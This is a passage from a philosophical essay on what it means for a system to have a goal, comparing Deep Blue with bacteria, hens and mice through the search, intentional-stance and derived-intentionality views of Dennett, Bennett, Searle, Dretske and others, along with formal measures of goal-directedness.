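*E. coli* fits most of the 1943 account. Attractant spreading from a source acts as a signal from the goal and changes what the cell does as it swims. The part about error fits less well, because the cell has no measure of its distance from the source and responds only to whether conditions have recently improved. Deep Blue is a harder case. Its opponent's replies corrected its play from one move to the next, but it received no signal from a checkmate 20 moves away and had to use its own estimate of the position. Read strictly, then,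 the account suits a bacterium better than a chess computer, while the search view implies the reverse.

Okasha gives two reasons to think that feedback alone cannot explain what it is to have a goal. A salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched, and it may do so even if the stream has dried up. Its behaviour still seems to have a goal, although no stream exists to send it signals. Conversely, a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, but hardly anyone would say that the marble has a goal. Okasha concludes that behaviour alone leaves too many candidates for "the" goal and that it is better to look inside the system. He suggests that the most promising thing to look for is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour.

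This supports only part of the search view. Okasha agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that what happens inside a system matters, but a system can act on a represented goal without searching. It can simply compare the goal with the present state and reduce the difference, as a thermostat does when it heats a room that is colder than its setting.

### Goals in biology

When biologists say that organisms aim at reproducing, they are often making a different kind of claim from the one that Tooby and Cosmides rejected. Okasha distinguishes three kinds of goal attribution in biology:

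- A process or behaviour has a goal because it reliably reaches a certain endpoint despite disturbances, as when a body keeps its temperature steady.
- An animal has a goal because it has a mental representation of some result and acts to bring that result about.
- An evolved organism has a goal because biologists can explain its traits by treating it as if it were a rational agent trying to survive and reproduce.

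The last kind is common in evolutionary explanations. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that they do this because they want the queen's offspring to live instead. Okasha does not think bees want this, because their nervous systems are too simple and their behaviour too rigid. The "want" describes the evolutionary function of eating the eggs, meaning its contribution to fitness.

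He still thinks this way of speaking captures something real. Most of an organism's traits contribute to the same overall result, so a biologist can treat them as means to a single end. The exceptions show that this is a factual claim and can be false. An ant infected with the liver fluke, a parasite, climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The parasite has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who explained the climb as one of the ant's means of reproducing would misunderstand it.

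The search view is about what happens inside the bee when it acts. Biologists who call organisms rational agents contradict it only if they mean that the organisms themselves reason.

### Matching the comparison

Describing Deep Blue by its objective and a bird by its inherited routines exaggerates the difference between them, because Deep Blue was also carrying out instructions. A fair comparison matches each feature of Deep Blue with the corresponding feature of the bird.

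| Part of the comparison | Chess | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the system | IBM's design team | Natural selection |
| The system | Deep Blue | An organism |
| Its objective | Winning | Fitness |
| A proxy that guides it | Material | Hunger |
| A ready-made response | A move from the opening book | A reflex |

Much of the contrast between Deep Blue and organisms disappears once their corresponding parts are matched. Hunger relates to fitness roughly as material relates to winning in chess. Each usually goes with the objective but can lead away from it, as when a program takes a pawn and allows checkmate, or a person eats until she is ill. Okasha's example of plankton shows the same gap in a simpler animal. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day in response to light, but Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved for something that goes with light, such as avoiding predators.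 An experimenter with a lamp can separate the two, because the plankton will respond to changes in the light even if the danger stays the same.

Some living things search too, so search separates Deep Blue from *E. coli* but not from a person deciding what to eat. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that evolution gave its author a drive to eat but left him to work out the specific behaviour of opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. In the same way, Deep Blue's engineers gave it a value for a queen and left it to find the moves that would win one. A person who thinks about what is in the fridge and picks what would best satisfy her hunger is comparing possible futures by a proxy, as Deep Blue did in a quiet position.

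The first row is the least exact match, because Deep Blue's designers had foresight and natural selection has none. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a screwdriver, which exists because a designer imagined it turning a screw, whereas a taste bud exists because many generations of ancestors liked sugar and reproduced. But this is a difference between the makers, and a maker's foresight does not automatically pass to what it makes. A screwdriver, for example, has no foresight and will not change shape to fit another kind of screw.

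### What survives the matching

Even after the matching, Deep Blue still differs from an organism in one way, because it had a term for winning itself, which could override material and the other proxies when the search reached checkmate. An organism normally has no corresponding term for fitness. Fear, fullness or sexual desire can override hunger, but these are proxies too, and no estimate of future descendants overrides them when they lead to behavior that reduces fitness.

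A person at the fridge is more like the altered program in the worked example, which scored checkmate as 0 and searched only for things that usually accompany winning. The real Deep Blue differed because it searched and could also recognize and prefer, within that search, the result its team had built it to achieve. A thermostat represents the temperature it is there to maintain but does not search. A person planning a meal does search, but hunger and taste guide the search. *E. coli* neither represents a target outcome nor searches for one.

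A chess program can test whether a position is checkmate by applying the rules, and it can do so during its search, before it commits to a move. An animal deciding whether to eat cannot check how many great-grandchildren will result. Even if it could count its surviving young, the answer would come too late to affect most of what it does. This may be part of the reason Tooby and Cosmides doubted that any computational system could have fitness as a goal. But Deep Blue could not calculate the result of most positions either, and it still had a term for winning. The difficulty of calculating fitness explains why organisms rely on proxies, but it does not show that a representation of fitness is impossible.

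The surviving difference may prove less than it appears to, because the term for winning had no effect on Deep Blue's move when the search reached no finished game. At those moments, Deep Blue differed from the person at the fridge only in what each would have done if the objective had come within reach. That is still a real difference, just as a smoke alarm with a battery differs from one without even when there is no smoke.

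The comparison also depends on which result counts as the machine's objective. IBM built Deep Blue partly for publicity, and nothing in the machine represented publicity. If publicity was the objective, Deep Blue no more represented its objective than a hen represents fitness. Okasha notes a similar problem in biology, where a trait has a chain of effects and biologists choose partly by convention which one to call its function. The best answer is to compare the standards by which changes to each system were kept. Natural selection keeps a trait if it raises fitness. Deep Blue's team raised the values for the pawns sheltering a king because they expected the machine to play better, not because of what the change would do for IBM's reputation. Winning is therefore the right counterpart to fitness, although someone interested in why IBM paid for the machine could reasonably match the two cases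 differently.

### People who know about fitness

Humans are an exception to the claim that organisms cannot represent fitness. A biologist can work out that a child inherits half of her genes and that a nephew shares about a quarter of them by descent, so two extra nephews count for as much as one extra child. She could then choose careers, partners and meals by comparing how many copies of her genes each would leave. Like Deep Blue, she would have a representation of her objective and a search that used it. The difference that remained after the matching therefore depends on what a given system uses to choose, not on whether it is a machine or a living thing.

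Almost nobody chooses actions by their effect on fitness. Hubinger and colleagues say that people tend not to place explicit value on how common their genes become, and knowing the theory does not seem to change this. Biologists who can calculate fitness still eat dessert because they like it. Many people do want children, which is closer to wanting fitness than hunger is, but people also adopt children and love them, and many parents stop at two when they could raise more.

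Most men never donate to a sperm bank, which is evidence against the view that people pursue fitness unconsciously and give other reasons for what they do. A man who unconsciously chose by fitness would find some reason to donate to every sperm bank that would take him, since each donation might give him children he would never have to feed.

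## The view that having a goal is a pattern in behaviour

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, began with an outside observer trying to predict what a system will do next. On the view he developed, a system has a goal if an observer can usefully predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants a certain result and will act sensibly to get it. The system may reach that result by search, feedback or some other means. Supporters of the search view, by contrast, look at what happens inside a system to find out whether it pursues a goal.

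### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's opening example was a chess computer. He described three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent might use to predict its next move.

An opponent taking the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, she could trace the electricity through its circuits until it printed a move, but a computer has too many parts for this to be practical. The physical stance is most useful when something is wrong. If the computer is unplugged, she can predict that it won't reply, which she couldn't learn from its program.

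Someone who takes the design stance towards a chess machine assumes that each part will do its job. If she has the program, she can predict the machine's move by following the instructions herself, unless the machine breaks down. People take this stance towards most artefacts and some living things. They expect a match to light when it is struck, and a gardener who prunes a shrub hard expects thicker growth without knowing the chemistry.

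From the intentional stance, she credits the machine with information, such as where the pieces are, and with goals, such as checkmate. She then works out the most reasonable move for a player with that information and those goals, and expects the machine to play it. This works only if the machine is well designed as well as in working order.

The intentional stance is worth taking when an observer has reason to expect a good design and the other stances are impractical. Dennett thought this was true of the best chess computers of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. For living things, natural selection is the reason to expect a good design. A visitor to another planet could work out what harms and helps the creatures there, and start to predict their behaviour by treating them as wanting to avoid what harms them and get what helps them.

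Two of the stances led to conflicting predictions about whether Deep Blue would sacrifice a knight in the last game of the 1997 match. Kasparov assumed that the sacrifice was not in the machine's opening book, which was a judgement about its design. If he had simply expected the machine to play the best move, he would have expected the sacrifice.

The intentional stance has a weakness in chess: to predict the machine's move, an opponent has to find the best move herself, and she will often fail if the machine plays better than she does. But she can still be fairly sure that it will recapture a queen and win the game.

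### Whether the machine really wants to win

Dennett thought it misplaced to doubt whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. His definition of an intentional system requires only that someone can explain and predict the machine's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. An opponent will work out the same move whether she calls what she ascribes "beliefs" or "Intentional whatnots". He added that anyone may refuse to treat the computer this way, but must then accept losing to it.

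This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks, as Gelernter did, that wanting involves caring. Such a person can accept all the predictions and say that Dennett has defined something other than wanting. Dennett conceded part of this. He did not claim that the computer was an adequate model of a human or animal mind, and he called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any human or animal, it is a machine for playing chess.

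His example of an animal was a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go, without knowing about its brain or its training, by supposing that it knows where the cat and the cheese are and that it wants to eat and to avoid danger. The chess player uses the same kind of reasoning, although the mouse wants more than one thing.

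Dennett also used a mouse to argue that animals learn more than movements. In his example, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food, and an experimenter then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Dennett expected it to take a fifth step. He treated this as obvious and reported no experiment. A fifth step would show that the mouse can vary how it reaches the bar, but not that it has food in mind, because a mouse that walked until it touched the bar would also take that step.

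### The program that brought its queen out early

Chess players usually keep their queen back at the start of a game, because an opponent can gain time by attacking it. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes Dennett's recollection of a chess program's designer who criticized a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the habit was a by-product of other computations, and nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

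If Dennett was right, searching a machine's memory for its goals can miss some that its opponents rely on. Deep Blue's tendency to trade pieces when its king was in danger is a similar case.

Cummins agreed that such descriptions are useful, but he wanted to know what it is about the system that makes them true. He imagined several ways in which a program could come to play like this:

- It considers its less valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if none of them has a good enough move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to find early in a game, so it soon reaches the queen.
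- It tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics. Good opponents frustrate them until it can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. In this case, Cummins said, the early queen is really the opponent's goal.
- It contains an instruction to bring out the queen early.

Cummins denied that the machine believes it should bring out its queen, even when its program contains an instruction to do so. The programmer believed this rule, but the machine only carries it out, just as a rubber band follows the rule of stretching when pulled. To believe the rule, the machine would have to represent it in a form that it could reason from and test against evidence.

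The difference between these programs hardly matters to an opponent who expects tomorrow's game to be like yesterday's, but it matters a great deal once something changes. Against a beginner who leaves the centre alone, the second program might leave its queen on its starting square, while the program with the instruction would still bring it out. If the designer stopped rewarding aggressive moves, only the first program would be likely to improve. The description "It thinks it should get its queen out early" is therefore much less reliable for predicting play in unfamiliar games than in familiar ones.

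Dennett wrote in 1971 that a successful intentional prediction does not confirm any particular account of how a system works. He compared describing something inside a brain as a "message" or a "command" to taking out a loan. The theorist has assumed something intelligent enough to understand the message, and must repay the loan by finding a mechanism that does the same job without understanding. He thought looking inside a system was the way to explain its intelligence, which we assume when we take the intentional stance.

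### Real patterns

If a system has a goal only because someone finds it useful to say so, goals may seem to be fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers this worry by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting the object open, but engineers use it to work out whether something will fall over. Dennett admits that people can also define useless points, such as the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he had ever lost. He argues that centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help people to represent real forces.

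Dennett made the idea more exact with a set of printed pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars, but some dots are the wrong colour. Giving the colour of every dot in such a picture takes 900 bits. A sender could instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so if nine are wrong, the exceptions take 90 bits and the description of the bars a few more. As the number of wrong dots grows, the second description stops being shorter, and in the noisiest picture the bars are impossible to see.

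According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He called this position mild realism. He located the pattern in what people and animals observably do, whereas the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that it must in the end be a pattern of structures in the brain.

The same test works for chess. Dennett estimated that the intentional stance usually eliminates only about 90 per cent of a player's legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, it takes about 4.9 bits to specify which one the player chose. If assuming that the player is trying to win leaves three equally likely moves, it takes only 1.6. That saves 3.3 bits per move, or about 150 bits in a game of 45 moves. Only someone who can work out which moves are good can make this saving, but they can reuse that knowledge in every game.

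This is a fair answer to the charge of fiction, because an observer cannot shorten a description unless what she describes has some order. But it doesn't explain which patterns are goals. The fall of a stone also has a pattern that a physicist can describe briefly, yet nobody thinks the stone has a goal.

### Thermostats

Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. As Bennett (1993) explained in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, this means saying that the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Many people find this absurd. Bennett mostly agreed with Dennett, but he thought these people had a good reason, unrelated to thermostats being artefacts.

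Bennett argued that although chemical explanations of an animal's movements go deeper, explanations in terms of what it wants are still useful because they bring together cases that otherwise have little in common. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. An observer who knows that it wants food can predict that it "will go after that rabbit somehow". Someone with a separate chemical explanation for each episode would have no reason to group them together. Bennett therefore proposed a "unity condition", under which talk of wants is legitimate only when it unifies behaviour that is otherwise unlike.

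He gave the example of an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The same stimulus always produces the same movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. A thermostat fails the condition for the same reason. Deep Blue meets it easily. The positions in which it attacked, defended or gave up a knight shared no single arrangement of pieces, and its moves in them were not alike either, but all of them were good ways of trying to win from those positions.

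Bennett allowed for error, since animals sometimes choose badly, as Deep Blue did. On his view, an animal can be trying to get food even when it can't succeed, as long as its situation is similar enough, given what it can perceive, to one in which it could. An animal that snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark can still be trying to eat.

Bennett pointed out that Dennett sometimes seemed to rely on this condition himself. Dennett had written that confirming a "much too simple mechanical explanation" of some behaviour counts against the more elaborate account. For example, once researchers had found a single rule that covers the *Portia* spider's detours, saying that the spider had a plan no longer explained anything about them.

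The unity condition makes having a goal a matter of degree, but Bennett noted that some things can still have no goals at all. I think the condition is the best amendment to Dennett's view, and it changes his view little, since it only makes explicit when the intentional stance is worth taking.

### A table that plays chess

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations that its makers wrote in advance. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence, because all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote the table.

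A chess version of the machine would store one move for every possible position. If its makers copied the moves from Deep Blue, an opponent would have the same reasons to treat both machines as trying to win. On the search view, only Deep Blue would be pursuing a win when it moved. On Dennett's view, it is hard to see how only one of them could have the goal.

Nobody could build the table. Shannon considered such a design in 1950 and rejected it because chess has roughly 10⁴³ possible positions. Any real machine that plays well must choose its moves without a complete table, so good play is evidence of some kind of processing. This does not answer Block, because he was asking what intelligence is and could use an impossible machine to make his point.

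Dennett's supporters do better to accept that the table has the goal but deny that it is intelligent. Block's argument was about intelligence, and a system might have a goal in the behavioural sense without being intelligent. Deep Blue used a small table of this kind when it played its opening moves from a stored list, and nobody thinks it started trying to win only after the list ran out.

A network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is a more realistic case between the table and the search. It can suggest a move directly from the position, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) notes that it plays at a high level even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and helps an observer predict what it does. If having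 a goal required search, the network would lose its goal when its makers switched the search off, even though it would still play to win.

Another objection is that two systems can behave alike for a long time and then differ. The two programs in the worked example differed only in how they scored checkmate, so an observer who never saw them near the end of a game would credit both with the same goal. Bennett suggests an answer, because he counts what an animal would do in other possible environments as well as what it has done. By that standard the programs differ all along, since one of them would pass up a forced mate. But the observer still has to find a position where they would play differently, and she may not know where to look.

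### Measuring goals from behaviour

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They asked whether an observer should explain a system as a "device", which responds to its inputs by fixed rules, or as an "agent", which acts to achieve some goal. If the observer starts by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

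They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Viewed as a device, the triangle follows a table that gives a move for each combination of its last move and what is directly in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables. Viewed as an agent, it heads for one of the four balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers calculated each path's average probability across all the tables and across all the goals. The table below gives these probabilities as negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

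| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely as the other. The indirect route also counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and few fixed rules would have led to it.

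The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. For this same path, the agent explanation did much better than the device explanation when the researchers allowed an agent to change its goal, but worse when they did not.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the same idea but measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal. They compare two predictions of what it will do. One assumes that it chooses at random, and the other that it pursues the goal with some level of skill. For a single choice between n actions, their measure is

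goal-directedness = max over β of E[log p(action | situation, β) − log(1/n)]

Here E is the average over what the system actually does, and p is the probability the goal-based model gives each action. This probability is proportional to exp(β × the action's expected value for the goal). When β is 0, all actions are equally probable, and as β rises, the best action becomes more probable. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the system's behaviour, so a system that often fails to choose the best action can still count as having a goal.

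Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model sets β to log 2, which gives the right direction a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of its predictions is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random model scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They also explain how to give such a mouse a negative score.

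In a test on a larger grid, enlarging the area that counted as the goal lowered the score of even a system that behaved perfectly. More ways of behaving would have done well, so its success was weaker evidence that it was aiming at anything. By the same reasoning, a win against Kasparov is stronger evidence that a chess program is aiming to win than a win against a beginner, whom almost any sensible moves would beat.

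MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. An observer has to choose what the goal might concern, and a bad choice can make the result worthless. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, which is the same problem as with the brick. If the observer leaves out what the system really aims at, the score may be misleadingly low. The measure also describes a system only in the situations it meets, so two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a difference in one early choice leads them into different surroundings.

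### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Their main argument is that behaviour does not settle how finely an observer should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it for later, or only to stop being hungry. Each description fits what the mouse did, and an observer can always add another detail. They say that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not a property that the system has on its own.

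They also doubt that the measure works for more than one agent. If two mice are racing for the same cheese and one turns away, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Chess is easier in this respect because the players take turns and one player's gain is always the other's loss, so minimax can treat the opponent as a simple rule.

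Some of their examples are less convincing. They point out that if there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so every mouse is equally directed towards it. But MacDermott and colleagues give every such mouse a score of 0, which is right if the score measures evidence, because a mouse's behaviour is no evidence that it wants cheese when nothing it does can affect whether it gets any.

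The argument about detail is stronger, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. Experimenters can rule out many of the descriptions by swapping the cheese for another piece, or by feeding the mouse first and seeing whether it still runs. Bennett and Dennett agree that where no possible test would distinguish two descriptions, there is no hidden fact about which one is right. A goal can be indefinite in this way and still be real, just as a hill is real even though nobody can say exactly where it begins.

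Observers also differ in the patterns they can use. Dennett cites the finding that expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both equally hard. The experts' knowledge lets them use order that was already on the board. Similarly, the mouse's score of 0.19 depends on an observer's choice to measure its interest in cheese, but once the observer has made that choice, the mouse's behaviour determines the score.

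A different worry is that people see goals too readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people treat machines as human-like. In one classic experiment, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described it as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with understanding because of superficial cues. Freire and colleagues accept that current AI systems can be given "as-if" descriptions involving goals, but treat whether these systems have intentions or understanding as a separate question. This fits Dennett's view better than it may seem to, because he did not think that feeling inclined to describe a system as having a goal was enough. The description must also help to predict what the system does.

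### Deep Blue and the hen

On Dennett's view, Deep Blue clearly had a goal, because its opponents could hardly have played against it without assuming that it would try to win. An engineer who knew its evaluation function could sometimes have predicted its moves better by assuming that it wanted a high score, because she would have expected the mistakes that the score led it to make. Kasparov did not know the evaluation function, so it was more useful for him to assume that the machine wanted to win.

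A hen is also predictable from the intentional stance if the observer chooses her goals well. An observer who assumes she wants food, safety and a nestful of eggs will be right more often than one who assumes she wants descendants, because the second would not expect her to sit on an empty nest. Bennett's condition may also rule out some of these wants. Saying that a broody hen wants to sit explains nothing if the sight of eggs simply makes her sit, but it explains a good deal if she gets back to her eggs by whatever route is open. A hen can therefore have goals in some of what she does and not in the rest.

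On this view, Deep Blue and the hen do not differ in kind. The hen has more goals, and they can conflict, as when she has to leave her eggs to feed. Deep Blue had one goal and pursued it with far more skill. Whether it compared futures matters only where that would change what it did.

The view is also least informative here. James thought that a hen on her first nest knows nothing of chicks, while a hen that has already raised a brood expects them. As long as both sit on their eggs in the same way, an observer has no reason to credit them with different goals. To tell them apart by their behaviour, the observer would need a situation in which expecting chicks affects what a hen does. For example, the observer could leave both hens with eggs that will never hatch and see whether the experienced one gives up sooner.

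## The view that a chess machine's goals are borrowed

Deep Blue's opponents could predict much of its play by assuming that it wanted to win. Searle thought such predictions showed nothing about the machine itself, because its states had only the meaning that people gave them. He made this case in "I Married a Computer", a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, published in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. Kurzweil had suggested that Deep Blue was thinking. Searle replied that it could not have been thinking about chess or numbers, because it had no way of knowing that its symbols represented chess positions or numbers.

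Philosophers call the kind of meaning that Searle allowed the machine "derived intentionality". A shopping list is about milk because people write and read it as a list of things to buy. A shopper's thought that she needs milk seems to have "original intentionality", meaning that it is about milk without anyone having to interpret it. Searle thought everything in Deep Blue was like the list, including whatever stood for winning. He said that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers.

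### The chess room

In 1980, Searle had imagined himself locked in a room with a program for answering written questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. By matching symbols with other symbols, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand Chinese. In the 1999 version, a man who has never learned chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions. He looks up what to do in a rule book and passes back more symbols, and these turn out to be winning moves. The argument runs:

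1. By following the rule book, the man runs a program that wins at chess.
2. He does not understand chess.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding chess, he would understand it.
4. So running the program is not enough, and no computer understands chess just because it runs one.

No one could carry out Deep Blue's program by hand. At one position a second, a person would need more than 1,200 years to match its search for a single move. Searle answered a similar objection by saying that his argument did not depend on anyone carrying out all the steps.

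The man might not stay as ignorant of chess as he would of Chinese. The Chinese word for "horse" refers to an animal outside the room, and he could shuffle symbols forever without finding out which animal. But a knight in chess refers to nothing outside the game and is defined by where it starts and how it moves, so players who lose one can use a coin. If he noticed which symbols could follow which, and which ones ended the exchange, he might work out the rules and so learn most of what the symbols meant. Searle could answer that the man would learn this by thinking about the symbols, which the rule book does not tell him to do.

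Kurzweil objected to the third step in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1999. He wrote that the man is only the central processing unit, and that any understanding would be spread over the whole program and the notes the man made while following it. In the same way, Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. Philosophers call this argument the systems reply. Searle answered that the man does not understand because he cannot get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole computer cannot either. In 1980 Searle had also imagined the man memorizing the rules and doing all the work in his head, so that no part of the system was outside him.

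The neuron example shows that a whole can understand something its parts do not, so the whole that the man is part of could understand chess even if he does not. To show that it does, Kurzweil would also need to explain how the symbols get their meaning.

Searle called the brain a biological machine and saw no objection in principle to an artificial one, made of different materials, that had the same power to cause consciousness. But he argued that a program only simulates what the brain does, and a perfect simulation of digestion will not digest a pizza. This comparison is awkward for chess, because a simulated player's moves can beat a real opponent. Searle described Deep Blue's victory as a series of electrical processes that people can interpret as beating the world champion.

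### Whether computation depends on an observer

That description relies on a distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains and molecules, and things that depend on people's attitudes. A piece of paper, for example, is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. Searle thought that computation in a machine depends on people's attitudes in the same way. In his view, Deep Blue in itself was a circuit with rapidly changing voltages, and its symbols could equally have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

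A simpler game shows how far this is true. Two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. If someone writes the numbers in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, each row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. Claiming a number is then the same as marking a square. A program that plays one game therefore also plays the other, and nothing inside it determines which game its symbols are about.

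Searle was therefore right that one program can fit different subjects, but it cannot fit just any subject. Dance steps would need the same structure of turns and endings as chess. Under each interpretation, the program also steers towards some final states and away from others. It would still steer towards the same states if an observer called them losses. Similarly, the new value for checkmate in the worked example changed the program's move, whatever anyone took the numbers to mean. So the outcomes Deep Blue tended to produce did not depend on an observer's interpretation, even if what its states were about did.

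### Aeroplanes and wings

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott answered commentators who said that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly". He compared denying that the machine thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must show how it arises from parts that are not intelligent, as it presumably does from neurons in the brain.

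He also distrusted what people say about their own thinking. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. She is unaware of the comparisons, so the right idea just seems to occur to her. If a computer did the same, anyone could see it laboriously checking all 10,000, and it would look as blind as Deep Blue.

McDermott called Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent, because it could not talk about the game it had just won.

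Comparing Deep Blue to an aeroplane is a good answer to people who object to how it chose its moves. Flying is moving through the air without falling, so it doesn't matter whether the wings flap. Likewise, if thinking about chess is working out what moves lead to, Deep Blue thought about chess in its own way. But the comparison doesn't answer Searle's objection that the machine did not know what its symbols represented, because an aeroplane's wings don't represent anything.

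McDermott came closer to Searle's question when he discussed the records of Deep Blue's calculations, which IBM refused to give Kasparov during the match. He said that handing them over would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. Chess masters could read the records as analysis of the game, but they could read a rival's notebook the same way, and a notebook has only derived intentionality.

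### How a state could earn its meaning

Searle's opponents usually agree that a symbol's meaning cannot be explained by the symbol alone. Another of Searle's essays, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, describes a common view that the brain contains something like sentences, and that what they mean is a separate problem from how they are put together. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how such sentences could have meaning without assuming a mind that interprets them.

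Dretske had agreed with Searle about the computers of the time. In a 1985 address to the American Philosophical Association, he said that even the most sophisticated ones lacked something essential to thought, because they had no access to what their symbols meant. He added in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986) that symbols count as information only if they are relevant to whatever is manipulating them. In 1988 he proposed a way for symbols to acquire that relevance.

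Lockery and Stich's *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) begins its account of the theory with what Dretske called indication. One thing indicates another if the two reliably go together. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk, for example, indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. A state represents something only if its job is to indicate it. A state can fail at its job, so a representation, unlike an indication, can be false.

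Dretske then distinguished two ways of explaining behaviour. Suppose a friend's garage door opens whenever the day gets hot. Heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This triggering cause explains why the door opened just now. A structuring cause explains why the friend connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of a furnace, perhaps to cool the house. Dretske thought that beliefs explain behaviour in this second way. A state's meaning can explain what an animal does if the state came to control the behaviour because of what it indicated.

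The thermostat does not meet this standard on its own account, because a person wired it and the explanation depends on what that person believed. Dretske found a case without such a person in the learning of a rat:

1. A light comes on in the rat's cage, and some state of its brain reliably goes with the light.
2. At first this state does not make the rat do anything in particular. Sooner or later, the rat happens to press a lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
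3. After enough rewards, the brain state starts to cause pressing. It gained this control because it went with the light, since a state that did not would have been no guide to when pressing paid.

The state now has the function of indicating the light, and Dretske was willing to call it a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". The experimenter decided when food would arrive but did not connect the state to the rat's paw.

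Deep Blue's rook feature also indicated something, a file free of pawns, but people set its value because they believed open files help a player win. On Dretske's theory, the feature is therefore like the thermostat, because its meaning depends on people's beliefs. The values that the team corrected with the help of an automated tool are harder to classify.

Millikan's theory makes it easier for a machine's states to have content, because the selection that gives a state its content need not happen within one animal's life. Dretske discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. The plant must have some internal state that tracks the season, but he did not count the change as an action because the plant had learned nothing. On Millikan's theory, the state could still represent the season if doing so helped the plant's ancestors to reproduce. Engineers can also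 do the selecting, as when they chose Deep Blue's rook feature for what it detected. The feature therefore had a function, which it could perform badly, and so it had a meaning, although the selection that fixed that meaning took place outside the machine.

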